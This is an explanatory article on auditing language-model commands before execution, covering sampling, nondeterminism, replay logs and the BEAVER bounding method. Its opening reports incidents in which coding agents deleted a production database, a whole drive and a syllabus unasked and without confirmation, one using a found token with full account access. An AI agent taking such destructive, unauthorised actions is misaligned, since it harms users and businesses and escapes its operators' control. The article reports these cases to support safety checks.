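# Auditing language model outputs before they are executed

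## From sampled text to an executed command

A language model is a program that generates text in small pieces and usually picks each piece partly at random. Developers connect such models to the command line, so that the computer runs the commands a model writes. If the computer also returns the results to the model, in a loop, the model is called an agent. Because the model picks its text partly at random, the same request can lead to different commands on different runs, and some may destroy data. A pre-execution audit is any examination of a model's output, or of the outputs it could produce, that finishes before the output takes effect.

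In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and cut rental businesses off from their customer records and bookings. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, said that nobody had requested a deletion and that the agent did not ask for confirmation first. The agent had run into a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted a storage volume to fix it.

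Railway, the company that hosted the database, published the command, a single web request sent with the standard tool curl. It contained an access token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API carried out such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them, although users who deleted a volume through the web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it. Crane thought the backups had been deleted too, but Railway said the deletion had only made them look unavailable. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

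Just before the request was sent, the whole command existed as text, so a person or a program could have read it and seen `volumeDelete`. But neither could have learned from the text alone that the volume held a live database, because the volume's identifier is an arbitrary string.

Other cases involve ordinary files. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records a user's report that Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent, was clearing a project cache when it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which erases a whole drive. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in 2026 Claude, asked to renumber pages, deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, though Dropbox had copies.

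### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

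The system then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, in this case "all". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "that" about 8% of the time. Most systems sample, because greedy decoding tends to give generic and repetitive text. The system adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes probabilities for the next position, and this repeats until the system picks a token that marks the end.

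A setting called the temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. It divides every score before the softmax. If u<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i, then

P(token i) = exp(u<sub>i</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(u<sub>j</sub>/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. A low temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer without removing them. Jurafsky and Martin round the probability of "that" at τ = 0.1 to zero, but the formula gives about four in a hundred million. The alternatives are eliminated only at temperature zero, which by convention means greedy decoding.

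In principle, greedy decoding with the same model and the same input always gives the same output. In practice, the services that run large models can return different outputs for identical input because of the way they carry out the computation, as Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, point out. (NaSh is their design for a command shell that takes requests in ordinary language.)

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>n</sub>,

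P(y | x) = P(y<sub>1</sub> | x) × P(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(y<sub>n</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>n−1</sub>)

These probabilities, taken over every complete response, make up the model's output distribution for that prompt.

### How text becomes an action

A model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which works roughly like this:

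1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current directory and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model and samples a response. The response contains either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. One of the tools is the shell, the program that reads typed commands and runs them. Its one required argument is the command.
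3. If there is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again.
4. When a response arrives with a message and no further tool call, the turn is over.

One user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt normally begins with the entire previous prompt, so an unlucky sample early on, or anything a command prints, can affect every later command. The distribution over sessions therefore depends on the state of the machine as well as on the model.

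After the model completes a tool call, the harness holds the full command but has not yet run it. Any check on a concrete command has to happen at this point in the loop.

### One request, two commands

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete log files older than 30 days, and the application keeps its logs in `/srv/app/logs`. The correct command uses `find`, the standard Unix program for searching directories:

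```
find /srv/app/logs -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
```

The faulty variant has the same seven words in a different order:

```
find /srv/app/logs -delete -name '*.log' -mtime +30
```

Both are valid, but `find` evaluates them differently. According to Debian's manual page, *FIND(1)*, `find` evaluates the expression from left to right for each file until the outcome is known. Tests such as `-name` and `-mtime` return true or false. Actions such as `-delete` have side effects and also return true or false. If there is no operator between two items, `find` assumes "and", so a single false result ends the evaluation for that file.

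In the correct command a file has to pass both tests before `find` reaches `-delete`. In the faulty variant `-delete` comes first and the file has gone before either test can protect it. Three invented files show the result:

| File | Last modified | Correct command | Faulty variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| `old.log` | 45 days ago | passes both tests; deleted | deleted |
| `today.log` | 2 hours ago | fails `-mtime`; kept | deleted |
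| `index.db` | 400 days ago | fails `-name`; kept | deleted |

The faulty variant also deletes directories. `-delete` can remove only empty directories, but it makes `find` process the contents of each directory before the directory itself, so each one is empty by the time `find` gets to it. If permissions allow, the command ends by removing `/srv/app/logs`. The optimiser in `find` does not prevent this, because it reorders tests for speed only in ways that preserve the overall effect.

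GNU, the project behind this version of `find`, warns in its manual that putting `-delete` first makes `find` try to delete everything below the starting point. A copy of the manual kept by DESY, the German physics laboratory, gives `find dirname -delete -name quux` as an example of a command that almost certainly does not do what its author intended. On a GNU mailing list (2022), a user reported losing every file in the current directory after typing such a command. The person who replied considered having `find` print a warning that the name test did nothing, but noted that the files would still have been deleted.

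Even the correct command depends on choices that the request didn't specify. Gyawali and colleagues use a very similar request, to delete all log files in a directory, as their example of hidden ambiguity. Such a request doesn't say whether to include subdirectories or hidden files such as `.system.log`. The correct command includes both, but it doesn't delete archived logs with names like `app.log.1`. It is also slightly stricter about age than the wording suggests, because `find` drops fractions of a day when it calculates a file's age, so `+30` matches only files at least 31 days old. If the user is happy with all of this, the command is correct because it does what that user meant, which can't be established by studying the command alone.

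### The distribution and the sample

Before the model responds, its possible outputs may include the correct command, the faulty variant and many others, such as versions that use `rm`, short Python scripts or a question to the user. Auditing the output distribution means asking what the model could produce for this prompt and how likely each output is. The answer depends on the model, the temperature and the exact wording of the prompt.

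Once the model has responded, auditing the sample means inspecting a single string. The string may have been an unlikely one for the model to produce, but it will not change between inspection and execution unless a program alters it, and a checker can read it any number of times. Gyawali and colleagues base their design on this property. They have the model write code, which other programs can analyse and a user can rerun without querying the model again.

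Randomness makes it hard to predict which command a language model will produce, but a reviewer can still read the command once it has been sampled and before it is executed. People often confuse these two audits when they treat randomness as a reason why nobody can vet a model's commands in advance.

Reading a command may still not reveal what it will do, because its effect can depend on the state of the system when it runs. The correct `find` command can delete different files tomorrow than it does today, and a command that starts a script does whatever the script contains at that moment. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GOEX* that people are bad at judging code by reading it ("pre-facto" validation). They argue that it is often much easier to check the outcome afterwards ("post-facto" validation), provided the system can undo the action or limit the damage. Their argument is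 good where undo exists, but in the PocketOS case the interface that received the request had no undo, and recovery depended on Railway.

### Enumerating, bounding and checking

B is the set of harmful responses to a prompt x. The probability of getting one of them, P(B | x), is the sum of P(y | x) over every y in B.

- **Enumerate:** list all the responses the model could give and examine each of them.
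- **Bound:** show that P(B | x) is no greater than some small number, with or without a list.
- **Check:** take the one response that the model gave and decide whether it belongs to B.

Enumerating and bounding are ways to audit the model's output distribution, while checking audits the sampled output. For the log files, a bound might be the claim that the faulty variant and everything equally destructive appear at most once in a million runs. A check would not measure how often the faulty variant appears, but it would have to recognise that variant when it was sampled.

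A check or a bound is sound if its guarantee always holds when its stated assumptions are true. For example, a proof that a command deletes only files ending in `.log` might assume that `find` on that machine refers to the GNU program. If it refers to a different program, the proof is still valid, but the command may delete files that don't end in `.log`.

Many checks are not sound, and for those the useful measures are rates. Recall is the share of bad outputs that the check catches. The false-positive rate is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. If r is the recall on the harmful commands that this model actually produces for this prompt, weighted by how often it produces them, and the harness blocks whatever the check flags, then

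P(a harmful command runs) = P(B | x) × (1 − r)

A check that is sound for the property "not in B" has r = 1, so the product is zero whatever the model's distribution. With a weaker check, the distribution matters. Because r is weighted by that distribution, a developer who measures recall on a collection of well-known dangerous commands is measuring a different quantity, which may not carry over to the mistakes a particular model tends to make.

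Recall alone is not enough to judge a check, because a check that refuses every command catches every harmful one but makes the agent useless. Less extreme checks can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful commands are rare. If 10 of 10,000 commands are harmful, a check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches nine of them but also flags about 100 harmless commands. A person who reviews the flags will see roughly eleven false alarms for every harmful command.

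## Why outputs vary, and what determinism would and would not fix

A language model's output varies between runs partly because developers choose to use sampling, and partly because of unintended rounding error on shared hardware, which can change the output even at temperature zero.

Sampling is the easier one to make repeatable. Software computes its random draws from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, lets users set the seed. LMSYS's post announcing this feature, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), explains that the server calculates noise from the seed and adds it to the token scores before picking a token. The same scores and seed always give the same token, even at a high temperature, while another seed may give a different one. A system that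 samples can therefore repeat its output exactly if the model's scores are the same each time, but they often differ between runs.

### How other people's requests change the scores

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, and round the result of every addition to fit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a three-digit example in which 1230 + 23.4 is 1253.4, which rounds to 1250. Because every addition rounds, the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the first step rounds the 0.1 away, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

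To score a token, a model adds up long lists of numbers, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among its cores. The division depends on how many requests are in progress, which *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a sum of four numbers. When there is only one request, two cores share its sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four, there is enough work for each core to handle whole requests, and the sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits.

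Servers process requests from different users together, in batches, because this is faster. A stranger's request can then affect someone else's output as follows:

1. The number of requests in progress sets the batch size.
2. The batch size affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers.
3. The order affects the last digits of each token's score.
4. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, those digits decide which one greedy decoding takes.
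5. One changed token can then change everything after it.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a near-tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares 512-token responses generated one at a time with responses regenerated on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but most responses then differed again almost immediately.

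Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads, a common explanation. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives the same result each time, and because text generation normally uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. On this account, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs.

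A possible remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A computation is batch-invariant if each request gets the same result, to the last bit, regardless of what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). At temperature zero, the company requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels (the small programs that do the GPU's arithmetic), all 1,000 were identical.

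Hardware and batch size also affect outputs. Yuan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) ran models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model on competition mathematics, they report standard deviations of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in response length, so the gaps between the extremes were larger. On the same test, accuracy varied by less than two percentage points for the two models that don't write out long reasoning. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation, because smaller rounding errors rarely change which token is most likely.

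Much of this variation is only in the wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server. The text changed on 790 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. A shell command leaves less room for harmless rewording, as the two `find` commands show.

Suppose that after `find /srv/app/logs` a model gives `-name` a probability of 98% and `-delete` 1%. Rounding errors are far too small to reverse that order, so greedy decoding would choose `-name` however busy the server was. Sampling at temperature 1 would choose `-delete` about once in a hundred runs, so for this mistake deliberate randomness is the bigger danger. But many models write pages of reasoning before a command, and rounding errors can reverse a near-tie between tokens anywhere in those pages, which can lead to a different command.

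### What deterministic serving costs in 2026

Two widely used open-source servers, SGLang and vLLM, offer batch-invariant modes. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce performance. SGLang's mode is off by default. Both servers also support repeatable sampling with a seed.

In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel reduced the deterministic time to 42 seconds. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

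Later tests found larger slowdowns. Xin and colleagues measured the built-in modes of both servers on larger models and found that each token took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. Gond and colleagues showed that one user's request can slow down everyone else's. When one request in a batch of eleven needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

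Researchers have since found faster methods, so speed is no longer a strong reason to reject determinism. CoRun processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, so the order of addition never changes and the server can keep most of its fast kernels. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, recomputes it in a fixed order and goes back wherever the two results differ. Detent, from November 2026, keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which one the server uses, and each token takes 4 to 17% longer than normal. Operators have to tune Detent to their traffic, and in the worst case, settings tuned for different traffic took about four times as long as the right ones.

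CoRun's guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version or number format, and Xin and colleagues promise identical output only within one deployment. An auditor who re-runs a request on different machines may therefore get different text, even if both sets of machines are deterministic.

Customers of hosted models usually have less control. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that this Anthropic model, released in June 2026, requires the temperature to be 1.0 or unset, so customers can't request greedy decoding. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in 2023 but promised only that outputs would "mostly be identical". In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user later found the parameter marked as deprecated in one interface and missing from another.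 Anyone who needs exact repetition will mostly have to run an open-weight model, which can be simple on a private machine. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time, since there were no other requests in the batch.

### Whether an audit needs a deterministic model

The claim that only a deterministic model can be audited has some merit. If outputs repeat, an engineer can reproduce a failure and study it. A developer can run a fixed set of prompts before and after an update, knowing that any difference in the outputs comes from the update. If outputs vary, a few runs can easily mislead. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs will all agree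 43% of the time.

Supporters of determinism often point to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Few developers read a compiler's output, and some people expect the same to become true of code written by models. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the software security company Trail of Bits, objects that compilers are deterministic and language models are not. But its main argument is about a different property, semantic preservation. A compiler is supposed to keep the meaning of the program it translates, and if it doesn't, it has a bug.

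Models can agree on a translation that is wrong. In an example from the article, three leading models were asked to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer, and all three gave the same answer, which changes what the function does. If the number is already the largest that C's integer type can hold, C doesn't define the result, whereas Python produces a larger number. Determinism doesn't guarantee a correct translation either, since a deterministic compiler with a bug would mistranslate the same program every time.

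The comparison therefore supports demanding correctness more than determinism, and correctness is harder to define for a request in ordinary language. The C standard largely defines what a program means, whereas the log-file request is ambiguous, and repeating it will not settle what the user meant.

Repeatable output on one prompt is also weak evidence about prompts that nobody has tried. Suppose a server runs the log-file request with a fixed seed and returns the correct command every time. The faulty variant still has the same probability, and a different seed might select it. Greedy decoding removes the alternatives, but only for that exact prompt. If the user writes "clear out" instead of "delete", the model computes new scores and may produce a different command. If the model ranks the faulty variant first, a deterministic server will return it on every run.

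Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme example of a repeatable but unpredictable process. They turn any text into a short string of characters by fixed rules, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the string without computing it. Language models are less erratic. Similar prompts usually get similar responses, so tests on old prompts provide some statistical evidence about new ones, but a developer can collect the same kind of evidence from a model that samples.

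Agents routinely send the model prompts it has never received before. Before it deletes anything, an agent might list the contents of `/srv/app/logs`, and the harness would add the listing to the next prompt. The file sizes and times in the listing change whenever the application writes to a log, so the model receives a new prompt each night even if the user types the same request. Deterministic serving guarantees the same output only for the same input, so it would not guarantee the same output from one night to the next.

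Agents' actions can also vary more than their conclusions. Khatchadourian, at IBM, ran agents several times on invented cases of faulty financial data. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case it decided to quarantine a record all three times, but called a tool that escalates to a person in only one run. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed that difference. Over eight runs, a small local model with temperature zero and a fixed seed repeated both its decision and its sequence of tools on 94% of cases.

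Changes to the harness can also make an agent more repeatable. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) added a step that rejects any plan that isn't in the required format before the agent can call a tool. The agents then behaved identically in all measured runs, and their success rate rose. But Khatchadourian warns that agreement over a finite number of runs doesn't prove that future runs will agree.

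An audit of one concrete command doesn't require determinism, because the text is fixed once the model has produced it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five dimensions of auditability: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. Repeatable output is not one of them. Determinism makes testing and investigation easier, and it is worth having where it is easy to achieve. But a model can be auditable without it, and a deterministic model can still be dangerous.

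### Replays and signed records

Engineers use "replay" to mean either sending a recorded prompt to the model again or re-running the surrounding program and feeding it the model's original responses.

Resending a prompt can reproduce an earlier output only to the extent that the model responds consistently. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a recorder for agent sessions, points out that providers change their models over time, so running an agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

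Feeding back recorded responses works even if the model is random. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a framework that logs each model response the first time and reads it from the log on every replay. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) says such a replay requires the same starting state, code and settings, and that the program around the model must behave deterministically. The log must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the session, and the replay must check that each recorded result belongs to the request it answers. An engineer can then reconstruct exactly how an agent came to issue the faulty `find` command, although the model might never issue it again.

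If the engineer changes the prompt to test a fix, the agent in such a replay may request something that the log doesn't contain. The outside world may also have changed since the log was recorded, and *Proof of Execution* (2026) guarantees only that a replay is consistent with the recorded context.

A log is useful as evidence only if people can trust that nobody has edited it. A harness can compute a hash of each response, a fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact text. Diagrid's *How does Catalyst achieve verifiability for steps that involve non-deterministic model responses?*, about the company's product for running agents, calls this "provenance, not repeatability". The record proves which output the system received at that step, but an auditor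 can't expect the model to produce it again. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) takes the same approach in a safety analysis tool, which logs hashes of every prompt and response because providers don't guarantee identical output.

A signature also does not show that a command is safe, since a harness can sign a faulty command as easily as a correct one. It shows only what the signer recorded, so it would still be valid if the operator of the harness had substituted another text before signing.

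If an outsider re-runs the prompt on the same model and gets the same text, that is evidence that the model produced it, and the outsider doesn't have to take the signer's word. The match need not be perfect. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites a finding that more than 98% of tokens match when someone regenerates an output with the same sampling settings, and reports that different providers' models produce much less similar text. A checker can also keep one mismatch from affecting later tokens by recomputing each token from the recorded text before it.

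Before running a command, a harness can check that its hash matches the stored hash of the command a checker approved. If `-delete` were moved to the front of the log-file command after approval, the hashes would differ and the harness would not run it. But if the checker had approved that faulty version, the harness would run it.

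## Enumerating the possible outputs

In principle, someone could list every command a model might produce, because the vocabulary is finite and developers cap the length of a response. In practice, the list would be too long to write out. The `find` command for the log files is roughly 20 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>100</sup>, different strings of that length.

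Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but plain sampling can produce any of them. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, however small. (A computer may round the smallest to zero.) The list would therefore include every harmful command that fits within the length limit, whatever the prompt. An auditor has to ask how likely a model is to produce the faulty `find` command, because under plain sampling it is always possible.

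### Truncated sampling

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next one. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) describes two common ways to do this. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add to at least p. The system then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add to one. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, "all", "the", "your" and "that" had probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Top-k with k = 2 keeps "all" and "the". Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three words, which total 0.92, so "that" can no longer be drawn.

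Truncation can rule out some mistakes. In the earlier example, where the model gave `-name` 98% and `-delete` 1%, top-p at 0.95 would keep only `-name`, so the faulty variant could not occur. But truncation selects by probability, regardless of harm. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that top-p can remove a word with a probability of up to 1 − p. After "My name", the early model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes "was", which is also a good continuation. If a model gave `-delete` a probability that high, top-p would remove the correct `-name`.

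The list of possible outputs is long even if it includes only the most probable tokens at each step. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) reports that covering 90% of the probability at a step takes an average of only three tokens for Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. Three choices at each step give about 3.5 billion strings of 20 tokens and 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> strings of 100. Listing the 100-token strings is infeasible, and to list the 20-token strings, a program would have to run the model on about 1.7 billion prefixes, which would take 20 days at 1,000 prefixes a second.

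The complete list of 3.5 billion strings would cover little of the same model's output distribution without truncation. If the three tokens cover 90% of the probability at each step, the listed strings cover 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of that distribution.

Counting three choices at every step may overstate the real variety. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a model's branching factor, the number of equally likely tokens that would make each step as unpredictable, on average, as it really is. It reports that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, reduces the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. If 1.2 held throughout a 20-token command, the effective number of outputs would be only about 38. But this number describes typical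 outputs, so an auditor who read all 38 could still miss a harmful command that appears once in a million runs.

### What an agent adds

These figures are for a single response, and an agent produces many. With three choices per token, ten commands of 20 tokens each give about 3 × 10<sup>95</sup> possible sequences. The agent also receives tool results between commands, and if each of the first nine commands could return any of ten results, the total would be about 3 × 10<sup>104</sup>, more than the number of 20-token strings without any truncation.

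Tool results also create a problem that faster computers would not solve. The model assigns a probability to each of its own tokens, but the auditor has no such probability for whether a directory listing will contain a particular file. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) distinguishes between analysing a model's text generation, where all the randomness comes from the model, and analysing a system that acts in an environment with its own randomness. An agent with a shell is the second kind of system, so an auditor who wanted to bound the risk of a whole session would need a model of the machine as well as the language model.

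Tool results may also make the language model itself less predictable. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, but that inserting unexpected text raises it again. An error message mid-session could well raise it too, though their experiments did not involve agents.

### How BEAVER bounds a probability

An auditor who wants only a bound on the probability of harm doesn't need to list every possible output. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) presents a program that examines the most probable part of the output tree and tracks the exact total probability of the rest. For one prompt, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response satisfies a stated property. It relies on an oracle, a deterministic test of whether a complete response has the property.

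BEAVER stores what it has explored in a trie, a tree in which each node is a prefix, meaning the beginning of a possible response. The root is the empty prefix, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a prefix is the product of its token probabilities, as for a whole response. At any moment, each leaf of the trie is in one of three states:

- **Safe:** a complete response that the oracle has accepted.
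- **Harmful:** a complete response that the oracle has rejected.
- **Undecided:** an unfinished prefix, or a complete response that the oracle has not yet judged.

The bounds on the probability of a safe response to prompt x are

P<sub>lower</sub> = Σ P(s | x), summed over the safe leaves s

P<sub>upper</sub> = Σ P(s | x), summed over the safe and undecided leaves s

The lower bound assumes that everything undecided is harmful, and the upper bound assumes that it is all safe. The true probability of a safe response lies between them, because every possible response is either already a leaf or a continuation of exactly one undecided leaf. The probability of harm, P(B | x), therefore lies between 1 − P<sub>upper</sub> and 1 − P<sub>lower</sub>. Unlike a statistical confidence interval, these bounds cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

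At the start the root is the only leaf and the bounds are 0 and 1. BEAVER then repeats three steps:

1. It selects the most probable undecided leaf.
2. If the leaf is an unfinished prefix, BEAVER runs the model on it once, which gives the probability of every possible next token, and adds a new leaf for each. If the leaf is a complete response, the oracle judges it.
3. It updates the bounds.

Suppose a user asks about a cluttered folder. The model answers with the complete command `ls`, which only lists files, with probability 0.90. With probability 0.08, it begins a command with `rm`, which deletes files. That 0.08 consists of 0.06 for commands that delete only temporary files, which the oracle accepts, and 0.02 for commands that delete the user's work. BEAVER leaves the remaining 0.02 of the total probability unexplored.

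| Stage | Safe | Harmful | Undecided | Bounds on a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | [0, 1] |
| After judging `ls` | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | [0.90, 1] |
| After exploring `rm` | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | [0.96, 0.98] |

The probability of harm is between 2% and 4%. An auditor doesn't need to list the thousands of strings that share the last 2% of probability, because together they can add at most 2 percentage points to the probability of harm.

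BEAVER stops when no undecided leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. Suresh and colleagues prove that no verifier of this kind can reach the same tolerance with fewer runs of the model. Their proof relies on the fact that adding a token to a prefix can never make it more probable. If a verifier has not expanded some unfinished prefix with probability above ε, then either that prefix or a shorter one leading to it is still an undecided leaf with probability above ε, so the verifier has not finished. Every such verifier must therefore expand all the unfinished prefixes above ε, and selecting the most probable leaf first expands only these.

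The method is feasible because the probabilities of different prefixes of the same length add up to at most one, so fewer than 1/ε prefixes of each length can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 runs of the model, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

A small tolerance does not guarantee a narrow gap between the bounds, because the probabilities of many small leaves can add up. In an example with shell commands, Suresh and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.08 and finish after eight runs with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91. Each undecided leaf is within the tolerance, but together they hold a third of the probability.

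BEAVER can save work by rejecting a prefix before the response is complete, if everything that could follow it would also be harmful. The optimality proof covers verifiers that wait for complete responses. In the shell example, early rejection saves three of the eight runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. It needs care with real commands, because later words can make a harmful command harmless. For example, `find /srv/app/logs -delete` deletes the logs, but adding `-help` makes `find` print its usage instructions and delete nothing. Rejecting the prefix would count that harmless command as harmful, and the upper bound could then be too low. A developer could instead define the property by the text alone, for example "`-delete` never comes before the tests". Early rejection would then be sound, because later words cannot undo a violation, but the rule would also forbid the harmless command.

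Storing a leaf for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in a modern vocabulary would take a lot of memory. In the experiments, BEAVER kept at most 500 tokens at each expansion and counted the probability of the rest as undecided, so the bounds remained sound.

### What the experiments found

Suresh and colleagues tested five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each. In the privacy task, a response broke the rule if it contained one of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked Enron corpus. In the secure-code task, the model continued a C or C++ file and the oracle searched the result for known insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the oracle was a classifier called Detoxify. Responses were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two. Most prompts included instructions designed to provoke a violation, so the results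 do not describe ordinary use.

BEAVER labelled a prompt risky if it could prove that the output had at least a 10% chance of breaking the rule, and safe if it could prove that the output had at least a 90% chance of following it. It left the other prompts undecided.

| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
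| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Across the five models, BEAVER left 46% of the secure-code cases and 21% of the toxicity cases undecided. It did better on privacy, where responses were shorter and the average gap between the bounds was at most 0.043 for every model. BEAVER can also label a case "safe" when up to one response in ten may break the rule, a rate few operators would accept for commands that delete files.

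Each prompt took about two minutes on the secure-code and toxicity tasks. Suresh and colleagues ran 32 prompts at once and finished all 300 in under 25 minutes on one GPU, or two for the largest model. This is practical for testing a model before release. But an agent sends the model a new prompt before every command, and a two-minute wait each time would be hard to justify when a checker could inspect the sampled command instead.

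The comparison method sampled complete responses at random, judged each new one and added its probability to a running total. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky with less than a quarter of the model runs. On secure code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached similar verdicts, but the comparison method needed 13 times as many runs. Repeated samples did not improve the comparison method's bounds, whereas BEAVER never runs the model on the same prefix twice.

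However, the factor of 7.6 exaggerates the advantage over ordinary testing. The comparison method had to prove its bounds with certainty, so it could count only the probability of the exact strings it had drawn. On the toxicity prompts, responses that broke the rule made up at least 68% of Gemma's output probability on average. The sampling budget allowed about 78 full-length responses, and a tester willing to accept a small chance of error could have flagged most of these prompts with far fewer.

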